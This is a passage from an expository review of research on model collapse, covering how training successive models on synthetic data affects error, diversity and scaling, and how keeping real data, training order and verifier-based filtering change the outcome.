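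Each round of sampling therefore spreads the data out a little more. By round 100 of replacement, every sample has gone through 100 shifts. Under accumulation, the average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, because many samples are only a few rounds removed from the real data. This sum still has no upper limit as rounds are added, and Kazdan and colleagues proved that with a fixed bandwidth, the test loss eventually grows without limit even under accumulation. They consider the rate too slow to matter in practice. The loss stays bounded if the bandwidth shrinks as the pool grows, as statisticians normally arrange.

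They tested this over 100 rounds on four standard toy datasets with shapes such as circles and interlocking moons, using 10 to 1,000 samples per round. The loss rose quickly under replacement and stayed fairly stable under accumulation. For some combinations of dataset and sample size, accumulation brought the loss below that of a model fitted to the real data alone. This can happen when the bumps start out too narrow, because some extra spreading then fills the gaps between data points and improves the fit.

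Biased sampling also always errs in the same direction. Suppose again that each synthetic batch has only 90 per cent of the variance of the data behind it. When the pool grows to *k* batches, its variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.1/*k*. After ten synthetic batches, the pool still has about 81 per cent of its original variance, compared with 35 per cent under replacement. After 100, it has 66 per cent, while replacement leaves almost nothing. The constant of 1.645 applies only to random errors. With biased sampling, accumulation greatly slows the loss of variance, but the variance still eventually approaches zero.

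### Language models trained on children's stories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained language models from scratch in every round, using the TinyStories dataset as the real data. They used a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and three Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and about 125 million. Each model went through its training set once and then generated a synthetic dataset as large as TinyStories.

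The table gives the test loss on real stories. The last column is for replacement with growing datasets, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried only with the GPT-2 model. The temperature was 1 except in the second row.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 4, growing datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not tested |
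| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

Replacement raised the loss in every row, and accumulation lowered it. By round 8 of replacement, the largest Llama model was producing invented words such as "lovedk", while the models in the accumulation runs still wrote coherent stories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also varied how long the first model trained, to check whether a poor first synthetic dataset had caused the degradation, and found no significant effect.

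The growing datasets isolate how much of the gap between replacement and accumulation comes from size. In round 4, they closed about a third of it, both with all the stories and with a fifth of them, whereas the regression formulas would predict about three quarters. Keeping old data therefore seems to matter more for these networks than the theory suggests, perhaps because a network makes systematic errors as well as random ones. This control is the best evidence in the experiment because the models in both regimes trained on the same number of stories for the same number of steps.

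Longer training is a simpler explanation for the falling loss under accumulation than anything the models learned from the synthetic stories. By round 4, each model trained on four times as much text as the first one, and so for four times as many steps. The first models had not trained for long enough, as the rows for a fifth of the stories show. Going through the same real stories three times cut the loss from 2.56 to 1.99, whereas adding three batches of synthetic stories cut it only to 2.28, so more passes through the real data would have been a better use of the computation.

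With replacement at a temperature of 0.3, the loss reached 9.85 by round 10, a perplexity of about 19,000. Accumulation worked almost as well as at temperature 1, even though the synthetic stories must have been much less varied. But the real stories were still in the training set, so a model could predict varied stories well and still generate monotonous ones. Four rounds are also too few to show a slow decline.

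Some of the damage in replacement experiments may come from how software handles random seeds. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) studied vLLM, a widely used program for generating text with language models. If a researcher sets one random seed for a whole batch, vLLM uses the same random draws for every prompt. Reusing that seed in the next round favours the same words again, and fine-tuning makes those words more likely each time. In one 1.6-billion-parameter model, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. Changing the seed every round kept it at about 0.95.

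Without the repeated draws, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted only slowly, although the other three became incoherent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also generated their stories with vLLM. The fault appears only if someone fixes the seed and reuses it, and Liu and Han did not see it at a temperature of 0.7, so it is unlikely to explain the extreme result at 0.3. Still, the fault is a reason to be careful with reports that models collapse within a few rounds of replacement, because a repeated seed would make discarding old data look worse than it is.

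### Molecules, faces and instructions

Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. They started from 40,000 real shapes and ran eight rounds. The test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, it jumped as soon as a model trained on synthetic shapes, then hardly rose after that, whereas in the regression formula every round adds the same amount of error. The single jump suggests that the first synthetic dataset was already missing most of the information that could be lost.

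Their experiment with faces was less favourable to accumulation. They trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, here 128, and rebuilds the image from them. To generate a new face, it starts from random numbers instead. Each model produced 163,000 faces for the next round. Under replacement, the models ended up generating essentially one face. Under accumulation, the error kept rising, but much more slowly.

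The generated faces also became less varied under accumulation. They still differed in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. The models could still represent glasses, because they could reconstruct a test photograph of someone wearing them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suspect that such details came to occupy a smaller part of the space of possible faces, so random sampling rarely produced them. That ability makes little difference to the next model, because it learns from the generated faces. The original photographs remain in the pool, but people with glasses make up a smaller share of it each round.

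Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned much larger language models, the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The real data was HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset for training models to follow instructions, and each round added about 12,500 examples. Over ten rounds, the loss on real data rose under replacement, while accumulation avoided collapse at all three sizes. The result for the 27-billion-parameter model matters because the models in the other experiments were much smaller, but fine-tuning is a gentler test than training from scratch. Under fixed-budget accumulation, the loss rose higher than under full accumulation but usually levelled off.

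### A contrary result with flowers

In an earlier experiment, image quality fell quickly even though all the old data was kept. Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet*, trained a small diffusion model on 1,023 photographs of flowers, then doubled the training set each round by adding generated flowers. The fourth model produced no acceptable flowers, and training for twice as long did not help.

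Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge this as "slightly contradictory evidence" and note the different architecture and much smaller dataset. They also write that collapse seems to occur only when each round adds twice as many images as the pool already contains. But Martínez and colleagues found degradation at all three rates they tried. The degradation was mildest when they added half as many images as the pool contained, but even then the fourth model's flowers were much worse than the first's.

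Random error cannot easily explain these results. If each round adds *a* times as many examples as the pool already holds, the regression argument gives a ceiling of 1 + 1/(1 + *a*) times the first model's error. The table compares this ceiling with the flower results. The third column covers systematic error, a distortion that each model adds in the same direction. The pool takes on a share *a*/(1 + *a*) of it every round.

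| Generated images added per image in the pool | Ceiling for random error | Systematic error absorbed per round | Real share in the fourth model's data | Quality of the fourth model's flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 times the first model's | 33% | 30% | much worse than at first |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 50% | 12.5% | no acceptable flowers |
| 2 | 1.33 times | 67% | 4% | worse still |

The fastest-growing pool did worst, as we would expect if the models were adding the same distortion every time. If the errors had been random, it would have done best, because it contains the most examples. A small diffusion model with about a thousand training images probably does have systematic faults, such as a tendency to blur. The evidence is thin, since Martínez and colleagues judged the images by eye and called their results preliminary. But the explanation agrees with what Kazdan and colleagues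 proved about fixed bandwidths, and it points to a weakness in the case for accumulation. Systematic errors build up slowly when every round adds the same number of examples, but if the synthetic data grows in proportion to the pool, they build up at a steady rate, almost as they do under replacement.

This could also be why better models have degraded less. The argument for a ceiling works well for a model that makes small, random errors, and large language models are presumably closer to that than a small network that generates blurry flowers is. Experiments are needed to show how close they are, and the published ones with large models cover only about ten rounds.

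### What these researchers expect

Schaeffer and colleagues made a forecast from the evidence, giving more weight to experiments that resembled how companies pretrain large models. They don't expect the average loss on real data to rise catastrophically or without limit if synthetic data accumulates alongside real data. They are less sure about scaling laws, which synthetic data may change in ways that nobody has measured under realistic conditions. They also leave open whether the real share of available data will approach zero.

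On rare cases, Schaeffer and colleagues agree with the people who warn about collapse. They expect models to lose part of the tail of the real distribution, and perhaps whole clusters of data, but do not know how much or how quickly. The theorems about accumulation are little help here because they bound average error or overall variance. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no work connecting the other kinds of collapse to whether data accumulates. The vanishing glasses are among the few direct observations of such a loss, and they come from an experiment that Gerstgrasser and colleagues, including Schaeffer, count as a success for accumulation. Schaeffer and colleagues expect minority groups to bear much of the harm from lost diversity, and they argue that this loss deserves the attention that has gone to the idea of models becoming useless.

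## The view that synthetic data slows progress even when old data is kept

Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng, Julia Kempe and their colleagues, mostly at Meta and New York University, argue that synthetic data can stall scaling even if no model is much worse than the one before it. Adding more data then lowers the test loss much less than before, or not at all.

A ceiling on the error doesn't rule out slower progress. In the earlier regression example, with 10 inputs and 111 examples per round, accumulation kept the error below 1.645 times the first model's error. The table compares the error under accumulation with the error from training on the same number of real examples.

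| Round | Examples in the pool | Error under accumulation | Error if every example were real | Real examples needed to match the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 111 |
| 4 | 444 | 0.142 | 0.023 | 81 |
| 10 | 1,110 | 0.155 | 0.0091 | 76 |
| 100 | 11,100 | 0.163 | 0.0009 | 72 |

By round 100, the accumulated pool is about as useful as 72 real examples. If all 11,100 examples were real, the error would be about 180 times lower. Accumulation may be enough for someone who only wants to avoid disaster, but paying to train on 100 times as much data has brought no improvement.

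### How a missing tail stops progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, start from the observation that a few things are very common in real data and many are rare. They describe this with a power law, in which the probability of the *i*-th most common item is proportional to i^−β. The items could be words, whose frequencies roughly follow such a law, or they could be facts or skills.

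Their simplest model only memorises. Each item has one right answer, which the model gives if the item appeared at least once in training. After *T* real examples, the error is proportional to T^−(1−1/β). With β = 1.5, eight times as much data halves the error.

Now suppose the training data comes from a generator that never produces anything beyond rank *k*. Developers may have caused this deliberately, by telling the generator to ignore unlikely tokens. It also happens without any such setting, because a generator trained on *T*₀ examples has seen few items beyond a rank of about T₀^(1/β). Apart from constant factors, the next model's error is

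error ≈ T^−(1−1/β) + k^−(β−1)

The second term is the floor. It reflects how often real data contains an item that the generator never produces, and no amount of generated data reduces it. Progress stops once *T* reaches about k^β. For β = 1.5 and a cut after the 1,000 most common items, that is about 32,000 examples. The memorising model then has these error rates:

| Training examples | All real | All synthetic | 99% synthetic, 1% real |
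|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 100 million | 0.20% | 2.4% | 0.94% |
| 10 billion | 0.04% | 2.4% | 0.20% |

With 10,000 examples, the synthetic data is as good as the real data, so a small experiment would not reveal a problem. The difference appears only when the model has learned nearly everything it can from the generator's data.

The last column shows the effect of mixing in real data. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that any constant share π of real data, however small, eventually gets the error falling again. The plateau lasts until *T* is about k^β/π, here about 3 million examples, and after that

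error ≈ (π × T)^−(1−1/β)

They call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period without any. But π × T is the number of real examples, so the mixture eventually does no better than its real examples would alone. In the table, 100 million mixed examples are as useful as 1 million real ones.

Synthetic data can still help a developer with little real data. With 1,000 real examples, the error is 9.4 per cent, and adding enough synthetic examples lowers it to 2.4 per cent, because the generator was trained on real data that the developer doesn't have.

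Another remedy is to collect real examples of the missing items. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that this restores the original scaling only if the new data starts almost exactly where the synthetic data stops. They call data from further out in the tail "worthless", which seems too strong. In the example above, enough real data on every item beyond rank 2,000 would still leave a floor, but would lower it from 2.4 to 0.7 per cent, an improvement most developers would welcome.

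Sampling at a low temperature thins the tail without cutting it off, so the error keeps falling, but more slowly. With β = 1.5 and a temperature of 0.9, halving the error takes about ten times as much data instead of eight. If each model also trains only on its predecessor's output, every round raises the error floor by the same amount.

### Greatest common divisors and Wikipedia articles

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on a task that closely fits it. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two random integers. The divisor is k with frequency proportional to 1/k², so small divisors are common and large ones rare. The network learned new divisors in bursts, which made it easy to see which ones it had mastered.

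A network trained on 300 million examples generated answers for training other networks. Networks trained only on these answers improved more slowly and failed to learn some divisors that networks trained on correct answers had learned. When the training data included some correct answers, the error levelled off and then fell again, as the theory predicts.

Their larger experiment used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into about 2.2 million sequences of 128 tokens. The model received the first 96 tokens of each and wrote the last 32, and they fine-tuned the next model on those 32. The first synthetic dataset was still useful, although its benefit levelled off with more data. The second was much less useful. Mixing in a random 2 per cent of the original data prevented much of the damage, and the loss again fell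 after a plateau.

The model generated the synthetic data at a temperature of 0.9, and at each step it chose only among the most likely tokens that together held 90 per cent of the probability. Such settings are common in practice, but they cut off the tail by design. The experiment therefore confirms that a missing tail slows progress, without measuring how much of the tail a model loses under ordinary random sampling.

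The recovery with 2 per cent real data is also less reassuring for language models. A divisor is either right or wrong, but a language model has to learn how likely each possible continuation of a sentence is. If 98 per cent of the examples come from a distorted distribution, the model will learn mostly distorted probabilities, however many examples it sees. Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge that full recovery is impossible in this case, because the remaining difference between the real and distorted distributions sets a minimum error.

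### How little synthetic data is enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved that a floor of this second kind exists in linear regression. The real examples follow the true weights w*, and the synthetic ones follow slightly wrong weights, w* + δ. The analyst pools all the examples and fits one set of weights. If a share *p* of the examples is synthetic and there are plenty of them, the best fit is the average of the two:

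(1 − p) × w* + p × (w* + δ) = w* + p × δ

The fitted weights are therefore wrong by p × δ, and squaring this gives the floor. Let c² be the average squared difference between the answers from the two sources. With *n* examples in total, *d* inputs and noise variance σ², the test error is approximately

error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

This holds when *n* is much larger than *d*. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The full theorem also covers inputs of unequal importance and penalties on large weights. It divides the error into the usual bias and variance, plus an extra term from the mismatch between the sources.

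The abstract of the October 2024 preprint gives 1 per cent as an example of a synthetic share that can cause collapse, while the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 gives one in a thousand. Both figures are illustrations, because in the theorem any constant share above zero leaves a floor on the error. The floor is proportional to the square of the share, so it is 100 times lower at one in a thousand than at 1 per cent.

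The table shows how much this matters if the synthetic source has the same error (0.1) as the first model in the regression example, which trained on 111 real examples. The last column gives the dataset size at which the floor equals the ordinary error from limited data.

| Synthetic share | Floor | Examples before the floor matters as much as limited data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | 400 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 10,000 |
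| 1% | 0.00001 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.0000001 | 100 million |

When one in a thousand training examples is synthetic, the dataset has to be about a million times larger than the one the generator learned from before the synthetic data does much harm. If language models behaved like this regression, a generator trained on 10 trillion tokens would do little harm at that share until its successors trained on about 10,000 times the estimated stock of public text. A generator with systematic faults, such as a missing tail, would do harm much sooner, because its errors don't shrink as its own training data grows. The claim about one in a thousand concerns an eventual limit and doesn't predict how the next model will perform.

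The experiments agree with the theory about the direction of the effect. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the damage disappeared only as the synthetic share approached zero. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on BabiStories, a dataset similar to TinyStories, with synthetic shares from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Even moderate shares slowed the fall in loss. The curves did not level off, but Dohmatob and colleagues expect that they eventually would. The evidence that a synthetic share of one in a thousand is enough to cause this levelling off therefore comes from the theorem, not the language models.

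### Whether larger models suffer more

A larger model can more closely fit both the real data and the faults of the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues studied this trade-off in a simplified neural network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the last layer. While the network has fewer adjustable parameters than training examples, making it larger tends to increase the damage from poor synthetic data. Once the parameters outnumber the examples, making it larger can reduce the damage but not eliminate it. In simulations with 500 examples, the largest networks did best when the synthetic data was good, and medium-sized ones did best when it was poor.

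They found something similar in GPT-2 models with 12, 18 and 24 layers. The larger models had lower loss when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens, but higher loss than the smaller models above about 30 billion. This comparison used only synthetic training data, so it doesn't show how model size matters when most of the data is real.

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that larger models tolerate more synthetic data, based on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and synthetic shares of up to 50 per cent. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the experiments compared mixing ratios and model sizes, whereas the theory concerns what happens as the amount of data grows. It does suggest that larger models are not necessarily more fragile in every practical sense.

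### Why both sets of theorems can be true

The accumulation theorems give an upper bound on a model's error, which is compatible with the lower bound from the scaling theorems. The regression example fits both, since its error stays below a fixed limit but never approaches zero. Even Schaeffer and colleagues, who defend accumulation, count this as a change in the scaling law.

The two groups make different assumptions about the source of the synthetic data. Under accumulation, the generator learned from the same real examples that are already in the pool, so its output repeats their noise. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the source's errors are independent of the analyst's real sample, which can make synthetic data helpful. Suppose an analyst has 111 real examples and adds 111 synthetic ones. If the analyst's own model generated them, the error rises to 1.25 times its original value. If they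 come from an equally accurate model trained on different real data, the error falls to 0.75 times the original, because the two sets of errors partly cancel. Text from another company's model could therefore help for a while, even though a constant share of it would eventually slow progress if its quality never improved.

*Model non-collapse* (2025) links the two views for models that estimate how often each kind of item occurs. If the share of real data eventually vanishes, even the best method scales worse than it would with labelled sources. If the real share always stays above some positive constant, the scaling is unchanged. In the regression theorem about one in a thousand, by contrast, there is a floor even when nearly all the data is real. The results probably differ because the generators in *Model non-collapse* keep learning from new real data and so improve each round, while the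 regression theorem assumes the source stays equally inaccurate however large the dataset becomes.

### The assumption that the source never improves

The assumption of a fixed source is probably the weakest part of the argument for strong collapse. The theorem describes a single round of training, not a sequence of models that learn from each other. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that realistic research should assume that datasets grow and data quality improves, since models write better text than they used to and developers are getting better at filtering. Both trends would reduce c² over time.

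The regression formula shows how much difference this could make. If the source always has the accuracy of a model trained on *n* real examples, c² is about σ² × d/n, and the total error becomes

error ≈ (1 + p²) × σ² × d/n

The error no longer has a floor, and even with half the data synthetic, it is only 25 per cent higher than it would be with the same amount of real data. But generators don't necessarily improve as the pool grows. If synthetic data accumulates and no fresh real data is added, each model is slightly worse than the last, and c² never falls. The objection therefore succeeds only if something besides earlier models' output keeps making the generators more accurate.

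Dohmatob and colleagues tested one way to improve the source, in which each new model relabels the synthetic examples before the next round of training. This restored the original rate of progress, but in their simulations the results were always worse than those from training on the real half of the data alone. The method also requires knowing which examples are synthetic, and someone who knows that could leave them out instead.

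### Synthetic data first, real data last

Changing the order of training can remove the floor even if the synthetic source doesn't improve. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, studied models that see each example once and adjust their weights after each one. If real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, the floor is again proportional to p² times the squared mismatch between the sources. The floor disappears if the models train on all the synthetic examples before any of the real ones.

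On average, each real example moves the model's weights towards the right answer, but in a mixture, synthetic examples keep moving them back. In two-stage training, where the real examples come last, the faults the model learned earlier gradually fade. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and up to 50,000 examples, the error levelled off with mixed training but kept falling with two-stage training. Li and Zou found the same pattern in a small image classifier and in a language model trained on WikiText-103.

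This counters the claim that a constant share of synthetic data must stop progress, but it doesn't make synthetic data a substitute for real data. In the proof, the number of real examples grows without limit, so a model trained only on real data would have no error floor either. With a fixed amount of real data, two-stage training also stops improving at some point. The synthetic stage gives the model a better starting point, but the remaining random error still depends on the amount of real data.

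Li and Zou worked out exactly when the better starting point is worth having in a model with a single weight. Synthetic training helps if

δ² + σ²/M < (distance of the untrained weight from the truth)²

where *M* is the number of synthetic examples and σ² is now the variance of the noise in their labels. Suppose the untrained weight is wrong by 1 and σ² is also 1. If the synthetic source is wrong by 0.9, six examples are enough to help. If it is wrong by 1.1, no number of examples will help.

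The method suits developers who generate data deliberately, because they know which data to use first. Contamination is harder to deal with, because the supposedly real data in the last stage may contain unlabelled synthetic data. That stage is then itself a mixture, and a floor returns. The floor depends only on the synthetic share in that stage, so even an imperfectly cleaned final dataset could greatly reduce the damage.

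### Evidence from contaminated web text

Most scaling measurements concern data developers generated on purpose, and some contradict the strongest predictions. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for instance, uses about 700 training runs to project that mixing rephrased web pages into ordinary web text lowers the loss models can eventually reach. But rephrasing a real page preserves much of its content, so the result may not apply to the unlabelled model output that crawlers collect.

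Few studies have measured that output directly. Barbaro and colleagues used a detector from the company UncovAI to flag synthetic text in FineWeb, an open dataset of web text. They then compared models pretrained on the original data, on the data without the flagged text, and on the data with some human text removed instead. The synthetic text seemed to make models worse, and a model trained on less data, all of it classified as human, did better.

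This is evidence that contamination already makes models worse, though the cause is uncertain. Detectors make mistakes, and the pages they flag may be worse in other ways, for example because many are spam. Ordinary quality filtering might then produce some of the same benefit. A comparison at one dataset size also can't show whether synthetic text raises loss by a fixed amount or stops additional data from helping. To find out, researchers would need to train models on increasing amounts of contaminated web text, with and without the synthetic part, and check whether the gap in loss widens.

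## The view that the selection of synthetic data matters most

Most of the theory so far assumes that synthetic data enters the next training set exactly as a model produced it. Developers who generate data deliberately usually filter it first. For example, they run generated programs and discard the ones that fail, or have a second model grade generated summaries and keep only the best. A fourth group of researchers thinks that this selection largely determines whether successive models improve or degrade, and that it can matter more than whether developers keep the old data.

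Some of the researchers who hold this view also produced the pessimistic results on scaling. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that generated data contains a lot of useful information, and that the hard part is telling the good examples from the bad.

### What a verifier adds

They first trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of five-by-five matrices, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1 per cent of the true values. When the model took the most likely token at every step, it was right 20.2 per cent of the time. They then used beam search to keep 50 candidate answers to each problem, and found that the model often produced a correct answer but failed to rank it first. At least one candidate was correct for 60.4 per cent of the matrices, but the candidate that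 the model rated most likely was correct for only 19.2 per cent.

A verifier that can tell good synthetic data from bad adds information the generator lacks. The information may come from a calculation, a program that runs generated code, a person's judgement or a model trained on other data. Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but only a moment to check that 89 and 97 do.

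Even a verifier that makes mistakes can help. Suppose a generator is right 70 per cent of the time, and a verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 630 of those pass. Another 300 are wrong, and 60 of those pass. The next model therefore trains on 690 answers, of which 91 per cent are right. In general,

accuracy of what passes = a × φ / (a × φ + (1 − a) × ψ)

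where *a* is the generator's accuracy, φ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and ψ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The table applies this to the same generator with other verifiers.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers kept out of 1,000 | Accuracy of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 70% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 500 | 70% |
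| The example above | 90% | 20% | 690 | 91% |
| Better at spotting errors | 90% | 5% | 645 | 98% |
| Very strict | 50% | 2% | 356 | 98% |
| Misleading | 60% | 80% | 660 | 64% |

Only the ratio of φ to ψ affects the accuracy. The very strict verifier rejects half the right answers but still produces the most accurate data, which may be worthwhile if generating more answers takes little compute. The formula doesn't account for which right answers the verifier rejects. If those are mostly the unusual ones, the data becomes more accurate but less varied.

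### How good the verifier has to be

Feng and colleagues proved a condition for tasks with two possible labels, such as deciding whether an email is spam. Let *p* be the share of generated labels that are wrong. The breaking point is

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited generated data, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if *p*, the share of generated labels that are wrong, is below the threshold p*, and perfectly inaccurate if *p* is above it. *p* is below the threshold exactly when the right labels that pass the verifier, (1 − p) × φ, outnumber the wrong ones that pass, p × ψ. For a verifier that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, p* is 0.82, so the generator could be wrong four times out of five and the next model would still learn the task.

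Without any verification, p* is 0.5. A generator that is right 70 per cent of the time would then need no verifier, because errors scattered at random cancel out in a large enough dataset. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that this treats synthetic data as real data with noisy labels, whereas a generator's mistakes usually depend on the question. A generator that is always right about seven topics and always wrong about three others is also 70 per cent accurate. More of its data would only teach the next model the same mistakes, and a verifier would help only if it were good at those three topics.

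The eigenvalue task is a harder test because the errors come from a real network. Feng and colleagues had their generator answer up to 10 million new problems, 50 times as many as it had trained on, and trained new transformers from scratch on the answers. The new models did worse than the generator without verification, but accuracy nearly doubled with a perfect verifier.

Feng and colleagues also tested verifiers that accepted every right answer and some of the wrong ones. The new models overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65, when the verifier accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers. About a third of the training answers were then right, compared with a fifth before filtering. Their theory predicts a threshold close to the generator's error rate, and they describe 0.65 as close. The generator's error rate was about 80 per cent, so the agreement is rough at best. One reason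 may be that a matrix has so many possible wrong answers that the right one can be the most common without being the majority.

In their other large experiment, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries, and had it summarise all the articles. Then they selected from these summaries in four ways and fine-tuned new models on the selected summaries. They scored the new models' summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a generated summary shares with the human one.

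| Who selects | What they keep | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | a random sample | worse than the generator with equal data, nearly level with more |
| An "oracle" with the human summaries | the highest ROUGE-1 scores | better than the generator at every selection rate |
| A fine-tuned Llama 3 | summaries it finds most probable | about the same as a random sample |
| The generator itself | summaries it finds most probable | better than the generator |

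When the oracle kept only the best eighth of the synthetic summaries, the new model even beat one trained on all 307,000 human summaries. But the oracle needed those human summaries to make its selection, and a developer who has them isn't short of real data. The result therefore shows more about what selection can achieve in principle than about how to train a model without human data.

Llama 3 was a poor judge of summaries, even though it wrote better ones than the generator. Feng and colleagues explain that a verifier's usefulness depends on how its errors relate to the generator's, as well as on its own ability. They suggest estimating p* before training, which requires some examples with known answers. In their experiments, verifiers with a higher p* led to better models.

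Feng and colleagues attribute the generator's gain from grading its own work to the articles, since self-selection picked easy ones from a pool much larger than the generator's own training data. In the eigenvalue task, where the model chose between answers to the same problem, self-selection gained nothing. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* is more optimistic. In its theory, models that filter by their own confidence avoid collapse even without real data, although this filtering cannot catch mistakes the model makes confidently. The two findings are compatible because avoiding collapse is easier than improving.

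### Verification over many rounds

Yi and colleagues studied repeated rounds of the process in linear regression. New synthetic data replaced the earlier data in each round, but each model trained only on output that had passed a verifier.

Their verifier has its own approximate version of the true weights. It answers yes or no, rejecting any example whose label is too far from what those weights predict. Suppose first that its weights are correct. Each round of filtering then moves the model part of the way towards them, and the error changes roughly as follows:

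new error ≈ ρ² × old error + ρ × sampling error of the new batch

Here ρ is the fraction of the model's distance from the verifier's weights that remains after one round. Without a verifier, ρ is 1 and errors simply add up, as they did in the earlier formula for replacement. With any ρ below 1, old errors fade. If every verified batch is as informative as the original real data, whose sampling error was *s*, the total error levels off at or below

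s × ρ / (1 − ρ²)

We can now compare verification with accumulation directly.

| Regime | ρ | Ceiling on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, no verifier | 1 | none |
| Replacement, weak verifier | 0.9 | 4.7 × s |
| Accumulation, no verifier | – | 1.6 × s |
| Replacement, moderate verifier | 0.7 | 1.4 × s |
| Replacement, strong verifier | 0.5 | 0.7 × s |

In this example, a verifier that removes more than about a quarter of the distance per round helps more than keeping all the old data, while a weaker one helps less. If the verified batches also grow from round to round, the error falls towards zero, which never happens with unverified accumulation in this model. So for an unbiased verifier, selection matters more than the regime, at least in linear regression.

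Real verifiers are biased, which makes the long-run result worse. Yi and colleagues prove that the models converge on the verifier's weights, whatever the truth is. A more selective verifier only makes them converge faster. Suppose the true value of some weight is 100, the first model's estimate is 110 and the verifier's value is 97. With ρ at 0.7 and no sampling error, the estimates over the next four rounds are 106.1, 103.4, 101.5 and 100.1. The last of these is almost exactly right, but the next two are 99.2 and 98.5, and the estimates keep falling towards 97. The final error of 3 is still much smaller than the original 10, but if the verifier's value were 85, the final error would be 15.

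Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal within a single round. In a simulation with a weak verifier, models trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than models trained on more. With little data, the benefit of removing random errors probably outweighs the harm from the verifier's bias, but with a lot of data the model learns that bias.

Yi and colleagues then trained a variational autoencoder on only 500 images of handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier scored the generated images for realism and kept the best tenth for each digit, which prevented the easy digits from dominating. With a verifier trained on all 60,000 real images, the distance from real digits fell quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.2 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on those 60,000 images. Models trained without a verifier degraded badly, and those with weaker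 verifiers stopped improving early or got worse.

The best verifier had seen 120 times as many real images as the generator. The experiment therefore shows that yes-or-no judgements can pass on most of what a verifier has learned from real data, but not that anyone can build a good model without needing that data. A developer who had all 60,000 images would get a better model by training on them.

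Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, over 15 rounds to summarise news articles. When they kept only the one-eighth of synthetic summaries closest to the human ones, the ROUGE-1 score rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting value. Replacement alone did no obvious harm, perhaps because the articles were real in every round and only the summaries were synthetic.

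### When people choose what they like

People online often select synthetic data without meaning to. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they prefer. The JourneyDB dataset contains only the enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when models repeatedly train on data selected this way.

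They assume that each picture *x* has a reward *r(x)*, which measures how much people like it. Someone who sees *K* pictures picks each with a probability proportional to e^r(x), so the best picture usually wins but not always. If *K* is very large and each model learns the distribution of chosen pictures perfectly, then after *t* rounds

probability of x is proportional to (original probability of x) × e^(t × r(x))

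The average reward rises in every round until the models produce only pictures with the highest reward the first model could reach. Even pictures that people like only slightly less disappear. Sampling error does not contribute to this loss, so larger datasets would not help.

The same formula describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models to give answers that people prefer. Developers who use this method normally add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the formula for repeated choice, the equivalent penalty is proportional to 1/*t*, so it weakens every round.

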